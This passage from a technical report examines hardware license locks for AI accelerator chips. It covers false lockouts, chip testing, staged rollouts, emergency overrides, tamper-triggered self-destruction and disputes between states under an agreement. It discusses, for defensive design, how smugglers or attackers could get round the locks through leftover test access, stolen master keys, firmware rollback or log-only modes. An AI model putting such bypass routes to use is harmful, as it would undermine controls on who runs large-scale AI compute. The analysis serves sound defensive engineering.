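Formal tools also treat every signal as a clean 0 or 1, while a real signal can be too weak or arrive late because of wear or a poor power supply. If a block has one of Petrie's glitch detectors, which can reset the block's allowance, engineers can prove "no false halt" only by assuming that the detector never misfires. Only measurements on manufactured chips can support that assumption.

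Some defenses against glitches may make accidental lockouts more likely. OpenTitan, another root of trust that MacDonald and colleagues examined, stores "true" and "false" as 0x739 and 0x1d4 instead of 1 and 0. These differ in eight bits, so one flipped bit cannot turn a refusal into an approval. But 0x739 takes up 11 bits, and if the firmware accepts only that exact value, a random flip in any of them would cancel an approval, whereas an ordinary "true" has only one bit that can flip. Repeating the whole check before stopping the chip would prevent most of these false lockouts.

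Even a correct chip stops if the authorizer's software fails to send a valid license. The recovery requirement doesn't cover this case, because it applies only after a valid license arrives. The authorizer could verify its signing software separately, and could generate both the license format and the chip's checking rules from one machine-readable description. That would keep the format and the rules consistent, though a mistake in the description would affect both.

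The authorizer could also run each license through a software copy of the chip's checker before sending it, starting from the totals the chip last reported. In the example, this would reveal the overflow before any owner loaded license 145. If the comparison was in firmware, engineers would have until license 144 ran out to correct it. If it was built into the circuit, they couldn't correct it, and the owners would only get a warning.

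## Testing manufactured chips and switching enforcement on in stages

Proofs can't cover real voltages, heat and wear, so engineers also have to test the lock on manufactured chips. This stage, post-silicon validation, begins when the first chips arrive from the factory and ends when the manufacturer decides whether to start mass production. *Logic Bug Detection and Localization Using Symbolic Quick Error Detection* (2017) reports that critical design bugs frequently escape earlier checks and are found only in manufactured chips.

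### What real chips add, and what a short schedule leaves out

The main advantage of testing on manufactured chips is speed. *Post-Silicon Validation in the SoC Era* (Mishra, Morad and colleagues, 2017) explains that a detailed simulation runs about a billion times slower than the chip. Starting an operating system, which takes seconds on a chip, would take years in the simulator. On a chip, engineers can therefore load, use and renew a license while ordinary software is running, and vary the voltage and temperature at the same time.

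A simulator can show any signal in the circuit, but on a real chip engineers can watch only about a hundred, and they have to choose them before manufacture. If a chip with thousands of security blocks halts wrongly, they may not be able to tell which block stopped it. Petrie also suggests randomizing when each block makes its critical checks, so that an attacker cannot disturb them all at the same moment. That would make a false halt harder to repeat, and engineers usually need to repeat a failure to diagnose it, so test chips should let them hold the timing constant.

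IBM built some of its tests into the POWER8, a server processor with more than five billion transistors. Small circuits called irritators triggered rare internal events at random, so engineers didn't have to find software that would cause them. An irritator in a license check could delay a license until the allowance is within a few cycles of zero. But irritators take up space and power, and if one that could cause a lockout still worked on chips sold to customers, a saboteur could use it.

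Manufacturers often set the launch date years ahead. Post-silicon validation comes last, so delays in earlier work leave less time for it. Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) found that most projects were behind schedule. Only 5% of respondents working on custom chips reported that the first silicon was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. Siemens EDA sells verification tools, and its chief scientist warns that the survey does not establish a cause. Still, a lock in a new accelerator will probably go through several versions of the silicon.

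Mishra and colleagues report that engineers typically switch off complicated features, such as security and power management, to get a new chip to start, and then restore them over several weeks. A license check would probably be among the last features to work, so its slowest tests, on hot, cold and worn chips, would be the easiest to cut.

A mistake in the lock could also delay the launch of the whole accelerator. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that tightening an AI chip's security may mean delaying or replacing the chip, which goes against commercial incentives. It predicts that, without a major effort, on-chip mechanisms will have irreparable flaws that let people bypass them. A manufacturer that found a rare false lockout a month before launch would face the same commercial pressure to ship the chip anyway.

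### A test sequence for the lock

Chips should go through these tests in this order because a fault in a counter or a date is much easier to recognize before voltage and temperature start to vary.

1. Load every counter with a value just below its limit and let it cross. This would have caught the HPE drive failure at 32,768 hours, the Boeing 787 power loss at 248 days and the Nvidia B200 hang at about 67 days. It would have missed the drives that failed at 40,000 hours. Cisco, in a notice about 40,000-hour failures in drives it sold, blames a firmware index that becomes invalid at that age. An hour counter takes only 43,800 values in five years, so a test can also step through all of them, at one a second, in about 12 hours.
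2. Move the clock through every day of the chip's planned life, with a restart and a renewal on each. The leap day that broke Azure is an obvious date to try, but VMware's software failed on an ordinary 12 August. Five years has 1,826 days, which takes about 30 hours at one a minute. The test should also cover the end date of every certificate, which would have caught Cisco's vEdge failure, and the date that the clock shows after losing power, which would have caught the PlayStation 4 problem.
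3. Cut the power while the chip records a license. This would catch the half-saved total described in the previous section. If a write takes 10 milliseconds, 1,000 cuts spaced 10 microseconds apart would cover it. After each restart, the chip should accept a new valid license and reject any that it has already used. An interrupted write might also leave an antifuse that reads as 0 when cold and 1 when hot. In a block that builds its nonce from antifuses, the nonce could then change while the owner was waiting for the license.
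4. Withhold renewals for eight days, about as long as Intoxalock's outage, and restart some of the chips in the meantime. Then deliver the licenses late, twice over and in the wrong order. The lockout of Intoxalock's drivers would have appeared in this test, as would the loss of license 7 when an owner of one of Petrie's firmware-licensed chips loads license 8 first.
5. Stop, slow and speed up each clock, and make the supply voltage dip and spike. Stopping the clocks one at a time would have shown that machines with Intel's Atom C2000 could not start without one minor signal. Slowing them would also expose a tamper check that mistakes ordinary drift for an attack.
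6. Repeat the tests at the hottest and coldest permitted temperatures, and on worn chips. This would have had a fair chance of catching the C2000's wear itself, though only with enough worn chips.

In the fifth test, engineers can try voltage dips of many depths and durations and plot the results on a grid. Some dips are harmless, and others make the chip compute incorrectly. A glitch detector that resets the allowance should respond only to the harmful ones.

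Engineers should compare the allowance with an independent calculation immediately after every license, instead of waiting for the chip to stop. Mishra and colleagues describe a general method of this kind, quick error detection, which adds checks to a test so that errors show up soon after they occur. In the earlier example of a 50-bit meter that overflowed after an early renewal, an immediate check would find the error within a second, while waiting for the false halt would take 2.5 days.

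Loading a high number into a counter does not age the circuit around it, so worn chips need separate preparation. Engineers speed up wear by running chips hot, often at a raised voltage. A common estimate of how much faster a chip wears in the heat is

e<sup>(*E*/*k*)(1/*T*<sub>1</sub> − 1/*T*<sub>2</sub>)</sup>,

where *T*<sub>1</sub> is the normal temperature and *T*<sub>2</sub> the test temperature, both in kelvins, *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *E* measures how strongly heat affects that kind of wear. If *E* is 0.7 electronvolts, a chip that normally runs at 80 °C wears about 13 times as fast at 125 °C. A 1,000-hour test then represents about 18 months of service. That is roughly when Cisco said its clock failures could begin, and well before the third year, when it expected them to become noticeable. Five years of wear would take about four and a half months in the oven, and a new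 version of the silicon would need its own test.

*E* differs between kinds of wear, and some kinds hardly respond to heat. An oven test can therefore reveal a problem but cannot guarantee a five-year life.

### Closing the test access

Engineers need write access to load a counter, but anyone with that access could raise the chip's allowance without a license. Mishra and colleagues note that many well-known hacks have used debugging features left in chips. Manufacturers often keep some of these features working after sale to diagnose faults in the field.

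The manufacturer should permanently disable write access to the license counters before shipment, for example by blowing a fuse. Because this changes the chip, engineers should then take a random sample of the changed chips, confirm that they can no longer write to the counters, and repeat the ordinary license tests. Features meant for test versions can easily end up in the product, as VMware's expiry date did.

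In Petrie's main design, the authorizer's public key is part of the circuit, so a laboratory that needs test licenses must either get real signatures from the authorizer or have a second key wired in for testing. A test key left in by mistake would unlock every chip in the batch. It would be safer for the authorizer to sign licenses for listed test chips, even if that slows the laboratory down.

A designer who wants to keep some access open could let the test connection reduce the allowance but never increase it. A smuggler would then gain nothing from the connection, but anyone who reached it could lock the chip, which would violate the requirement that outsiders cannot cause a lockout.

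### Why a large trial can miss an old-age fault

Suppose a manufacturer puts 100,000 chips into service for 30 days and none of them locks wrongly. That is 72 million device-hours, which sounds like strong evidence. If false lockouts occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in *n* device-hours is e<sup>−λ*n*</sup>. This falls to 5% when λ*n* is about 3, so the trial gives a 95% upper bound on the rate of

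3/*n*, or about 4.2 × 10<sup>−8</sup> per hour.

A million chips run for a combined 8.76 billion hours a year. At the upper bound, they would have 365 false lockouts a year, or one a day. One false lockout during the trial would raise the bound to about 4.7/*n*, or 577 a year. To lower the bound to ten a year, the 100,000 chips would have to run for three years without a false lockout.

Even that calculation assumes that an old chip is no more likely to lock than a new one. After 30 days, no chip in the trial has run for more than 720 hours. If a defect that depends only on age were going to stop every chip at 32,768 hours, the trial would still record no failures, however many new chips it included.

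NASA researchers Butler and Finelli found a similar problem in aircraft software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. Butler and Finelli add that if the chance of failure changes with time, testers would have to put the system into a state typical of each age and test it there. Testers can do this for a license meter by loading its counters with high values.

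Voting between different block types relies on separately written programs failing independently, and Butler and Finelli also doubt that testing can prove that they do. Suppose each of three programs fails once in 10,000 hours, and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year-long test would probably show no joint failures, and engineers who then assumed independence would think the system more than 300 times as reliable as it was. The paper discusses an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, each given a million inputs, had far more errors in common than would be expected if they failed independently.

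But Butler and Finelli's own figures imply that a license check would be quicker to test than an autopilot. An autopilot may handle ten inputs a second, so testers cannot easily test it faster than real time. If a system handles one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, they calculate that testing to the same one-in-a-billion target would take only 16 days. They warn that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and they exclude such systems from their argument.

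Renewals are slow inputs of this kind. If 1,000 chips each processed a renewal every tenth of a second, they would complete 864 million in a day. If none were wrongly refused, the upper bound on the wrongful refusal rate would be about 3.5 in a billion. A million chips with weekly licenses would then have at most one wrongful refusal every five and a half years, as long as the test licenses resembled real ones. The example signature error in the previous section, which rejects one valid license in a billion, would probably appear within a few days. This test does not suit a block that uses one antifuse bit per license, because its 2,000 bits would run out in 200 seconds.

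Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in every case. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood concludes that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be justified scientifically. A manufacturer could reasonably quote a measured rate for how often a chip lock randomly refuses ordinary licenses, but not for a defect that stops the whole fleet.

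### Logging before locking

Before enforcing a lock on customers' chips, the manufacturer can run the lock in log-only mode. The chip performs every check and records when it would have stopped, but keeps running. Someone then compares each entry with the authorizer's records. If the authorizer had approved the chip, the entry records what would have been a false lockout.

Each false lockout deserves an investigation, even if it affects only one in 100,000 chips. The cause may be a random fault, or the chip may be the first to reach a value that all the others will reach later. Investigators should check whether the chip is unusually old or busy, or has restarted unusually often. IBM treated a POWER8 bug exposed by ordinary software as one that its validation had missed. A chipmaker could likewise investigate why its laboratory tests missed each false lockout, and then add a test for it.

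Log-only trials miss some problems. Owners have little reason to renew on time when a lapse has no consequences, so careless lapses may fill the log and hide real faults. The trial also never tests the circuit that halts the chip. Because jobs keep running, it cannot show whether management software would respond to a lockout by moving work onto other chips that are about to lock, as Azure's did.

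Log-only mode is easy to add to Petrie's firmware design. In his later design, it would need a circuit that lets a security block work without any allowance, and a smuggler could use that circuit to evade the lock. The authorizer could instead issue 90-day licenses during the trial, while software records whether seven-day licenses would have arrived in time. This would keep the lock on and leave a wide margin for late licenses, but it would not test how the security blocks handle short licenses.

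A trial also delays enforcement. With the invented figures used earlier, 10,000 smuggled chips would do about $8.2 million of harm in a month, and a three-day lockout of the whole approved fleet would cost $21.6 million. If preventing such a lockout were the only benefit, a month's trial would be worthwhile only if it had at least a 38% chance of doing so. If the lockout were permanent and cost $4 billion, a 0.2% chance would be enough. Running the trial on the first chips sold, before smugglers have many of them, would do much less harm than delaying enforcement on a mature fleet.

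### From a few chips to the whole fleet

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent an update to its Falcon software on Windows computers. More than eight million of them began crashing and restarting repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch that was five months old:

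1. In February, CrowdStrike released a version of Falcon with a new type of detection rule. The definition of the rule listed 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20.
2. In the tests, the 21st input was always a wildcard, which matches anything, so the program never tried to read the missing value. The first rules that CrowdStrike sent to customers had the same wildcard and caused no trouble.
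3. A new rule in July required a specific value for the 21st input. CrowdStrike's checking tool approved it because the tool also expected 21 inputs.
4. Customers' computers received the rule, tried to read a value that wasn't there, and crashed.

CrowdStrike did not release this kind of content in stages. If it had first sent the rule to 1% of those computers and waited even an hour, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of more than eight million. By the evening of 29 July, ten days after the crashes, about 99% of its Windows installations were online again.

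A license file could fail the same way if it has an optional field for approved workloads that the authorizer leaves blank for the first two years. Every test and renewal could succeed until the first license that used the field. Google's Service Control failed in a similar way, when blank fields reached code that had never run. Test licenses should therefore cover several different values for every field, including a blank. CrowdStrike now tests each field of its rules using values other than wildcards.

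It also now sends new rules to a small test group, then to larger and larger groups, with a waiting period at each step. For a chip lock, the wait has to be longer than a license lasts. With seven-day licenses, a three-week wait would include about three renewals, while a one-day wait might include none. A possible sequence is 1,000 chips, then 1% of the fleet, then 10%, then the whole fleet. New firmware, new license formats and changes of signing key should each go through this sequence, since any of them could stop chips that had worked for years.

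The early groups should be whole jobs or whole sites. If a fleet of 100,000 chips was running 100 jobs of 1,000 chips each, and the manufacturer switched the lock on in a random 1% of the chips, every job would have about ten of them. A false lockout on any one of those chips could stop the job it was in. If the manufacturer switched the lock on for one complete job instead, false lockouts couldn't stop the other 99.

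The rollout should also stop automatically if too many approved chips lock, much as Azure's controllers stopped making repairs after a set number of servers had failed. This stop should not switch off enforcement that is already working, because smugglers could then lock a few of their own chips on purpose to free the rest.

CrowdStrike's customers can now choose when and where they receive new rules. Chip owners should have some choice too, so that a hospital or a company near the end of a training run can wait for a later group. But an owner who could wait forever could avoid the lock entirely, so the delay needs a limit, such as 60 days.

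Owners must be able to reinstall older firmware during the rollout. Petrie's firmware design uses rollback protection, a stored minimum version number that can only rise, to stop owners from reinstalling firmware without the lock. If an update raises that number and contains a bug, owners cannot go back to the version that worked. The manufacturer should raise the number only after the update has reached the whole fleet safely. This delay gives smugglers a few more weeks to use the older version.

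Staging works well for defects that appear soon after a change. It gives much less protection against a fault that appears after 40,000 hours of operation, because chips in the first and last groups may be only a few months apart in age. To catch such faults before customers do, the manufacturer should run some of the first production chips continuously and set their counters forward so that they stay, say, a year ahead of the oldest customer's. Some of these chips should run at full load and never restart, to expose faults like the B200's. Others should restart every day, to expose a shortage of fuses or problems with the clock's battery.

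A handful of chips in each group is enough to find a counter that always fails at the same value. Wear is less predictable, and only real use or heating in an oven will produce it. If 1% of chips lock because of wear by a certain age, a group of 100 chips that old has a 63% chance of including at least one that has locked, and a group of 300 has a 95% chance. The test chips also have to stay ahead of customers' chips by more than the time needed to find the cause, correct it and deliver the correction. If the fault is in the silicon, a year's lead may not be enough.

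### What should block a release

The manufacturer and the authorizer should agree on the pass marks before testing begins, since a launch date makes it tempting to explain away a bad result. The table's limit of ten random false lockouts a year per million chips and its eight-day outage are examples, and each product would need its own figures. The table also includes a test to confirm that unlicensed chips stop. The five requirements from the previous section still need their proofs.

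| Claim | Evidence required | Result that blocks release |
|---|---|---|
| Age alone never stops a licensed chip | Proof for the final design, and tests with counters loaded across every limit and through every hour of the planned life | Any false halt, or a counter that can reach its limit within the planned life without a proof that the chip keeps running |
| No date stops a licensed chip | A restart and a renewal on every day of the planned life, on every certificate's end date and after a lost date | A valid license refused on any date |
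| A power cut cannot ruin a chip | Power cuts throughout a license write, checked hot and cold | A chip that refuses the next valid license or accepts a used one |
| An eight-day outage stops no chip that still has allowance | Renewals withheld, delayed, repeated and delivered out of order | A chip that stops early or refuses a valid license that arrives late |
| Ordinary electrical disturbances do not cancel an allowance | Clock and voltage tests at both temperature extremes | A reset caused by a disturbance within the chip's rated limits |
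| Wear does not cause false lockouts | The full sequence on chips aged to the end of the planned life | Any false halt on a chip whose computing circuits still work |
| Random false lockouts stay below ten a year per million chips | Hundreds of millions of accelerated renewals and about 2.6 billion device-hours in log-only mode or limited enforcement | An upper bound above ten a year, or any false lockout without a known cause |
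| An unlicensed chip stops | Expired, forged, reused and missing licenses on chips ready for sale | A chip that keeps computing after its allowance and any grace period have run out |
| Nobody can use the test access after shipment | Attempts to write to the counters of randomly chosen finished chips | Any successful write, or a test key that still works |
| No single update can stop the whole fleet | A staged rollout with a rehearsed automatic stop, and a group of chips older than any customer's | An update or license format that reaches every chip at once |
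| A locked chip can return to service | A rehearsed repair on chips locked by each fault in the sequence | A fault with no tested repair |

Testing chips against the limit on random lockouts takes longer than most launch schedules allow. Collecting 2.6 billion device-hours on 100,000 chips takes three years, so no manufacturer could do it before the first sale. A manufacturer could start selling the chips with the lock in log-only mode or with long licenses, and shorten the licenses as the device-hours accumulate.

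## Recovering locked chips, and lockouts that cannot be undone

Even careful testing will miss some bugs that cause false lockouts, so owners need a way to get a locked chip running again. The lock should stop ordinary computing but leave a small recovery system switched on. That system has to identify the chip, report why it locked, and accept a new license and repaired firmware. If any of these functions depends on a part of the chip that the lock disables, a temporary lockout can become permanent.

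### What a locked chip must still do

The authorizer can't license a chip it can't identify. If a tamper response has wiped the chip's private key, the chip can no longer prove its identity. The manufacturer would have to inspect the chip and give it a new key, and the authorizer would have to link that key to the chip's old record.

A locked chip should report which check failed, when it failed, its counter values, and its firmware version. Crashed firmware cannot report anything, so a separate circuit should save the name of each step as it begins. If the last saved step is "checking signature", engineers can start by examining the signature check.

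A new license also needs a clear path into the chip. Petrie suggests that some security blocks in his embedded design could control the switches that carry messages around the chip. If licenses had to pass through those switches, the chip could never start, because every block begins with no allowance and keeps its switch shut. Testers would notice this the first time they turned on a chip, unless a test mode held the switches open. Petrie says the circuits that deliver licenses need less security than the blocks, since the blocks' security doesn't depend on anything outside them. That is true for keeping out forgeries, but a fault in those circuits can still lock out an honest owner, so they need to be as reliable as the blocks.

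Firmware repairs can fail in a similar way. If the firmware checks the license before it starts its updater, a bug in the license check blocks the update that would fix it. The updater should be a small, separate program that runs first, checks the manufacturer's signature and ignores the license.

If rollback protection blocks the last working version, the manufacturer can sign the old code again under a higher version number. This brings back any vulnerability that the faulty version fixed.

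Petrie and Aarne suggest that each license could also specify the oldest firmware version it permits. If a clerk typed 120 instead of 12, every chip that loaded the license would stop, because no firmware that new would exist. A corrected license would fix this unless the chips had stored the higher number as their minimum. In that case, the manufacturer would have to number its next release 120.

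Petrie and Aarne point out that chips without a network can receive licenses and updates by any other channel. For secure sites, they suggest data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction, so that licenses can enter without secrets leaving by the same path. An inbound-only link doesn't suit Petrie's main security blocks, because the authorizer needs their nonces before it can sign anything. He estimates that sending the nonces takes about 10 kilobytes, presumably for each chip, which is enough for about 600 blocks. A chip with 10,000 blocks would need 160 kilobytes, and a site with 10,000 such chips would need 1.6 gigabytes. That fits easily on a memory stick, but the chips must stay powered until the courier returns, or their nonces will change.

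### Updates that chips must install

Petrie and colleagues propose forced updates, perhaps every three months, which would make owners install such repairs. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) explains how this could work under an international agreement. A clock on the device would track each firmware version's lifetime, and when that lifetime ended, the device would lock or fall back to a baseline ruleset. Every member of a group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, would have to sign each new version.

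When firmware expires, repairs reach every chip that stays in use. HPE announced its second drive defect about seven months before it expected the first failures, but a customer who missed the warning could still lose data. Drives that required an update every three months would have received the fix in time. Aarne and Petrie would give the first firmware a lifetime of perhaps one month, so that owners install bug fixes even sooner.

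But a short lifetime leaves little time to test the fixes. The staged rollout suggested earlier goes to 1,000 chips, then 1% of the fleet, then 10%, then the rest. With a three-week wait after each of the first three groups, the last group gets the update on day 63. If the old firmware expires on day 90, those owners have 27 days to install the new version. If it expires on day 30, about 90% of the fleet locks 33 days before it gets the update. A manufacturer could avoid this by skipping the stages, but then a faulty update could stop every chip.

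Aarne and Petrie propose extending the old version's lifetime if the approvers cannot agree on the next version and every device would otherwise lock. An extension would also solve the rollout problem, since the approvers could keep the old version valid until the new one had passed all its stages.

It is hard to decide how many approvers should sign an extension. If one is enough, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones in its own data centers. If there are three approvers and an extension takes two signatures, any two can refuse to sign and make demands of the third. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's key in a sealed device that numbers everything it signs, so that the approver could not secretly sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

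Petrie and Aarne would also let an update change who can sign later updates and how many signatures they need. This could cause a lockout that no firmware repair can undo. If an update lists three signers but requires four signatures, the chips will reject every later update, including one that fixes the mistake. The sample code in their paper counts valid signatures but does not check that the list has enough signers. The chip should make that check before it installs a new list. It should also require the new signers to sign the update that appoints them, to prove that their keys work.

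Where a feature only verifies how chips are used, Petrie and Aarne say voluntary updates are enough, because each chip can prove which version it has. If an update is late, the chip keeps running and the delay shows up in a report. They see a weakness for agreements between rivals. A state could delay its own updates until the others had installed theirs, and would then be the only one still able to break the new rules.

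### Emergency overrides

An override lets chips run when the normal licensing system has failed. Anyone who steals it can use it too, so a designer has to weigh how quickly it restores service against how much unlicensed computing it would permit.

A single master key is the fastest option to use remotely, because one person can sign a license for any chip within minutes. It is also the most dangerous. Petrie warns that someone who stole the authorizer's private keys could produce unlimited licenses, and so could someone who stole a master key. If the matching public key is built into the circuit, nobody can revoke the stolen key. With the invented figures used earlier, 10,000 smuggled chips would do $100 million of harm a year for as long as they lasted.

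A quorum requires several parties to sign, so a thief needs several keys. Reaching the signers might take hours, or days if they don't keep staff on call. To save time, a designer might require three signatures on an ordinary license but only two on an emergency one. A thief could then steal just two keys and sign emergency licenses. The chip could limit the damage by accepting, say, only four emergency licenses in its life, each lasting three days, so that two stolen keys would allow at most 12 days of computing per chip.

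Reserve licenses let the owner restore locked chips without contacting anyone. The authorizer signs them in advance, and the site stores them in a sealed container that inspectors check. In an emergency, the owner breaks the seal and loads them. If 10,000 chips each have one seven-day reserve license, a dishonest owner gains at most a week of extra use per chip, which would do about $1.9 million of harm at the same invented rate.

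Reserve licenses don't work with every design. Petrie's firmware accepts only rising license IDs, so a reserve numbered 20 becomes useless once the owner has loaded license 21. Giving reserves their own numbering would fix that. His main security blocks cannot use reserves after a power cut, because they start with new nonces. The blocks that build their nonces from a license count have predictable nonces, so the authorizer could sign the next license early. It would have to supply a new reserve after each renewal.

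The times below are estimates.

| Override | Time to restore service | Unauthorized use it could permit |
|---|---|---|
| Master key | Minutes to hours | Unlimited, on every chip that accepts the key |
| Quorum of parties | Hours to days | Unlimited if enough signers collude or lose their keys, unless the chip limits emergency licenses |
| Sealed reserve licenses | Minutes, with no outside contact | The reserve period, once per chip |

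None of these would help a chip that rejects valid licenses. The override, like a baseline ruleset, would need its own signature checker. Attackers would then have two checkers to target and would need to defeat only the weaker one.

### False alarms that destroy chips

No override can restart a chip that has destroyed itself. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways for a tamper response to do this:

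- **Voltage.** Capacitors charge during normal operation. When sensors report tampering, the capacitors discharge into critical parts of the chip and burn them out.
- **Antifuses.** The chip contains thousands or millions of antifuses and works only if they are in a particular pattern. An alarm permanently switches many of them.
- **Heat.** A small electrical pulse ignites nanothermite on the chip's surface.

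Each can go off by mistake. If a chip needs all of its million antifuses in the right state, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of switching by itself, the chip has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing each year. Sensors add to the risk. Petrie and Aarne suggest a network of sensors that can each trigger the response independently, so that an attacker can't disable the whole system at one point. Ten such sensors would produce about ten times as many false alarms as one.

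Petrie and Aarne set no numerical limit on false alarms, but the cost is easy to estimate. In a fleet of a million chips, one false alarm per thousand chips a year would destroy 1,000 chips annually. The smuggling estimate cited earlier implies a price of $36,000 to $50,000 per chip, so the owners would lose $36 million to $50 million a year, not counting interrupted work. Over five years, they would lose about 0.5% of the fleet, which is below the 1–2% rise in cost that Petrie and Aarne consider a significant burden. At one false alarm per hundred chips a year, the five-year loss would be about 5%, which reaches even their higher figure for features that regulations require.

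These averages assume that chips fail separately. Petrie and Aarne's list of possible sensors includes one for the rate of temperature change, which could detect some attacks. A failed coolant pump might set off that sensor on all 72 accelerators in one of Nvidia's NVL72 racks, a loss of about $2.9 million at $40,000 each. A defect with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of destroying the whole fleet would cost an average of $40 million a year, the same as the separate false alarms. But the owners would lose $40 billion of chips at once and could wait years for replacements if it happened.

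Hardware security modules, sealed devices that protect cryptographic keys, are the closest existing equipment. Petrie and Aarne found four on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US government standard, made by IBM and Private Machines. They also found little public information about how these devices resist tampering, probably because the makers think secrecy helps security. This secrecy makes it hard for a chip designer to learn how often cold during shipping or a flat battery sets off a false alarm.

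The designer would therefore have to measure the false alarm rate. Aarne and Petrie propose testing the self-disablement mechanism on a random sample of finished devices to confirm that it responds to tampering. Measuring false alarms requires the opposite test, on chips nobody has tampered with. The manufacturer could disconnect the destructive part on 3,000 chips, then ship, store, chill, unplug and run them for a year. If no alarm went off, the rate would be below about one in a thousand a year with 95% confidence. The test could still miss a rare event that affects every chip, such as a bad batch of batteries failing after four years.

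Erasing data would do much less damage than burning circuits. Petrie and colleagues describe an early version that wipes the chip's memory and the code it needs to start. After a false alarm, the manufacturer could inspect the chip and reload the code. Petrie and Aarne also discuss deriving a secret key from the physical properties of the enclosure. Opening the enclosure changes those properties, which destroys the key. This method needs no battery, so a dead battery couldn't cause a false alarm. However, reading the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks.

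The argument for permanent destruction is that an attacker, too, may be able to reload erased code. Petrie and Aarne note that one rogue employee at the manufacturer could leak the firmware, and a sophisticated attacker could then use it on every captured chip. This matters most when the attacker is a government that has seized thousands of chips. Erasure is the better choice for a data center that inspectors visit, since someone would probably notice an attempt to reload the code.

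### Phones that stopped after a repair

Apple's "Error 53" shows how a security check can wrongly disable a device after an ordinary repair. By February 2015, some iPhones and iPads had stopped working when their owners tried to update them or restore their factory settings through a computer. Apple's software checks that the Touch ID fingerprint sensor matches the device, according to a support document quoted by eWeek. Many affected customers had previously paid an independent shop for a repair, usually to a cracked screen, according to Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC.

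Apple first called the error "the result of security checks designed to protect our customers", as Business Insider's *Apple just apologized for the bizarre 'Error 53' bug that bricks iPhones* recounts. On 18 February 2016 it apologized and said the check was a factory test that it had never intended to affect customers. If the second explanation is right, Apple made the same kind of mistake as VMware, which left an expiry date for test versions in its finished product.

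The phones were recoverable because they could still accept new software from a computer. Apple released an update that let customers restore them and offered possible refunds to people who had already paid for a replacement, according to Fortune's *Apple apologizes releases update to fix broken iPhones* (2016). MacRumors' *Apple Releases Updated Version of iOS 9.2.1 to Fix Devices Bricked* (2016) reported that Touch ID stayed off until an authorized shop had repaired the device. Keeping Touch ID off is a sensible response to a part that might not be genuine. Similarly, an accelerator with an unrecognized network component could lose access to large clusters but keep running small jobs.

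The repair came at least a year after the first failures, in the same month that The Guardian publicized the problem and about a week after a Seattle law firm filed a class action.

The ACCC took Apple to court, and in June 2018 a judge ordered Apple Inc. to pay A$9 million. According to the Federal Court's 2018 judgment in *ACCC v Apple (No 4)*, the penalty was for wrongly leading at least 275 customers to believe that they had no right to a free remedy because someone else had repaired their device, not for disabling the devices. The amount was less than two hours of Apple's net income for the previous financial year, and the judge had to consider whether a company of Apple's size would treat it as a cost of doing business.

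Compensating customers may have cost Apple more. After the ACCC notified it of the investigation, Apple set up a program that eventually covered about 5,000 Australians, according to the ACCC's *iPhone and iPad misrepresentations cost Apple Inc $9 million in penalties*. Apple offered them a replacement, a refund or reimbursement, according to the court.

Data centers often buy equipment under negotiated contracts, so consumer law may not protect them. Their contracts should specify who pays for a false lockout and whether an outside repair changes that.

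### When one country's chips stop

Under an international agreement, the owner of a locked chip may suspect a rival government rather than a bug. One reason, according to Aarne and Petrie, is that a state that had secretly defeated the lock on its own chips could disable everyone else's by refusing to sign their updates.

Some designs would make an accident look even more like an attack. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two blocs that don't trust each other could each supply a security processor for every device, which might lock whenever the two processors' outputs differed. A bug in either processor would stop chips in both blocs, and each side could blame the other.

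Advance notice, shared logs and joint diagnosis could help settle such disputes. The points below are inferences from how the designs work, except those attributed to a named proposal.

The parties could promise to announce any refusal to renew a license, say, three days before the license ends. If chips then stopped without an announcement, everyone would treat the lockout as a fault and begin repairs. It could still be sabotage, however, because a saboteur wouldn't announce an attack. Notice would also give a party that was breaking the rules three days to finish what it was doing.

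Logs could show where a renewal failed. Petrie and colleagues point out that a license proves that the authorizer issued it, but that it is harder to prove that nobody issued one. An owner would also have to prove that the authorizer received the request. If the authorizer signed a receipt for every request, a receipt without a license would suggest that the authorizer was at fault. If a license arrived but the chip reported an invalid signature, the parties could run the license file through another copy of the checker to see whether the problem was in the file or the chip. In the two-processor design, they could compare both outputs with the published specification. The logs have to be stored outside the chip, because a tamper response that destroys the chip could destroy them too.

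To diagnose a lockout together, the parties could keep some untouched chips from each production batch in neutral storage. Engineers from both sides would load one with the locked chip's firmware, counter values and last license. If the stored chip also stopped, the cause would probably be a shared defect, and other countries' chips might soon stop too. If it kept running, the engineers would look for a local cause, such as the power supply, or for changes to the locked chip.

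The pattern of failures would also be evidence of whether a lockout was deliberate. Aarne and Petrie would assign chips to customers as randomly as possible, so that nobody could direct a sabotaged batch to a particular buyer. If one country owned 30% of the chips and a random defect stopped 20 of them worldwide, the chance that all 20 would be in that country is about one in 29 billion. If all 20 were there, the parties could rule out bad luck, but they still couldn't assume an attack, because a bug can also affect one country first. A bug that depends on the local date would reach Beijing 13 hours before Washington in winter, and until the American chips stopped too, it would look as if someone had targeted China.

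Even a complete diagnosis might not reveal whether someone had planted the defect. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They recommend that rivals design the system together and justify each choice in detail, which would make a planted flaw harder to hide. Investigators could later check those justifications, but the same flaw could result from carelessness or sabotage.

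An investigation could take weeks, so the agreement should let chips keep running in the meantime. One option is an automatic 14-day extension, available once a year to any party that reports a false lockout. A party could abuse it by faking a lockout after the others had refused to renew its licenses, but it would gain only two weeks. The extension would not help if a false tamper alarm had destroyed the chips. Their owner would have to wait for replacements, possibly from the country it suspected of the attack.
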